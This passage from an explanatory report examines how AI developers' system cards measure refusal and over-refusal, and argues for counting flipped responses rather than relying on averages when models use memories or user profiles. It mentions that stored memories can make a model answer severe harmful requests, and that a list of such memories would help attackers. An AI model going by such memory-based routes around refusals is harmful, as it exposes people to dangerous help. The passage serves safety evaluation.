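A list showing which memory makes a model answer which severe request would help an attacker. The evaluator could withhold the list until the developer has fixed the problem, while still publishing the number of newly answered severe requests. Using invented users, as Guo and colleagues did, avoids exposing anyone's private information.

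### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish safety results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give average rates of safe responses and over-refusal. They do not compare refusals with and without stored memories or a user profile.

Some of the tests involve information about the user. OpenAI tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. This test is the closest to a personalized condition, but the card reports only overall scores. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk.

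OpenAI introduced dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026. The Astra card reports the results in six categories, including eating disorders and self-harm, with protections for teenagers switched on. It compares Astra with an earlier model, so it shows which model follows the rules for teenagers better, but not how Astra's responses to the same requests change when the user is identified as a teenager.

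Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 tests one model with and without the system prompt used on the claude.ai website, which gives the model the developer's standing instructions. With the prompt, the share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.34%. This resembles a comparison of baseline and personalized conditions, but the prompt contains general instructions, not information about a particular user. The card includes no refusal tests with memory or a user profile, and it doesn't report how many responses changed in each direction.

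OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes cite the lack of a significant difference as reassurance. OpenAI's card calls a worse result on hateful images "not statistically significant", without declaring a margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes slightly lower election integrity results as "within the margin of error".

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the same phrase for long conversations about child safety. Without a system prompt, the new model responded appropriately in 84% of them (± 6 points), compared with 89% (± 5 points) for Mythos 5. If these are independent 95% margins, the difference could range from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 3, so the percentages don't show that performance stayed the same. Anthropic also had experts read the conversations, and they found that the model had kept its core protections.

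The cards follow some of the practices that a claim about personalization would need. Anthropic gives error margins and reports several kinds of harm separately. OpenAI divides its biology requests into three groups, which reveals changes in opposite directions. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol responded safely to a larger share of severe requests (99.8%, up from 94.3%) and dual-use requests (98.0%, up from 91.1%), but answered a smaller share of harmless ones (96.4%, down from 98.9%).

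These cards are from September 2026, and reporting may have changed since. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later cards, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a newer one from Anthropic.

### When is an average enough?

An average can be enough when harmful responses are very rare in the new condition, because the share of requests that newly get a harmful response can't be larger than the share that get one at all. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 0.47% of the harmful test requests. If Anthropic used the same requests with and without the website's instructions, those instructions can't have changed more than 0.47% of the responses from harmless to harmful. That may be an acceptable limit for ordinary harmful requests, but severe ones would still need their own test.

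The average is also a nearly complete summary when there are few flips and they all go the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B on their own computers and through a commercial service to check whether the service affected refusals. In four comparisons of 100 requests each, the refusal rates differed by 1, 1, 1 and 3 points, with between one and three flips. The 3-point difference must have come from three flips in the same direction, so none cancelled out. The researchers also reported that the difference was within 10 points in every comparison, instead of just saying that they had found none. But someone has to count the flips first to know that the average is a good summary.

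After that, the average can be useful for tracking a stable system. A developer might send the same requests to a personalized chatbot every day, with the same settings and invented users. If the refusal rate moves by more than it usually does between reruns, something has probably changed, and the developer can examine the individual results. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, so the developer should count the flips again after any change to the model, memory system or instructions, and occasionally even without a known change.
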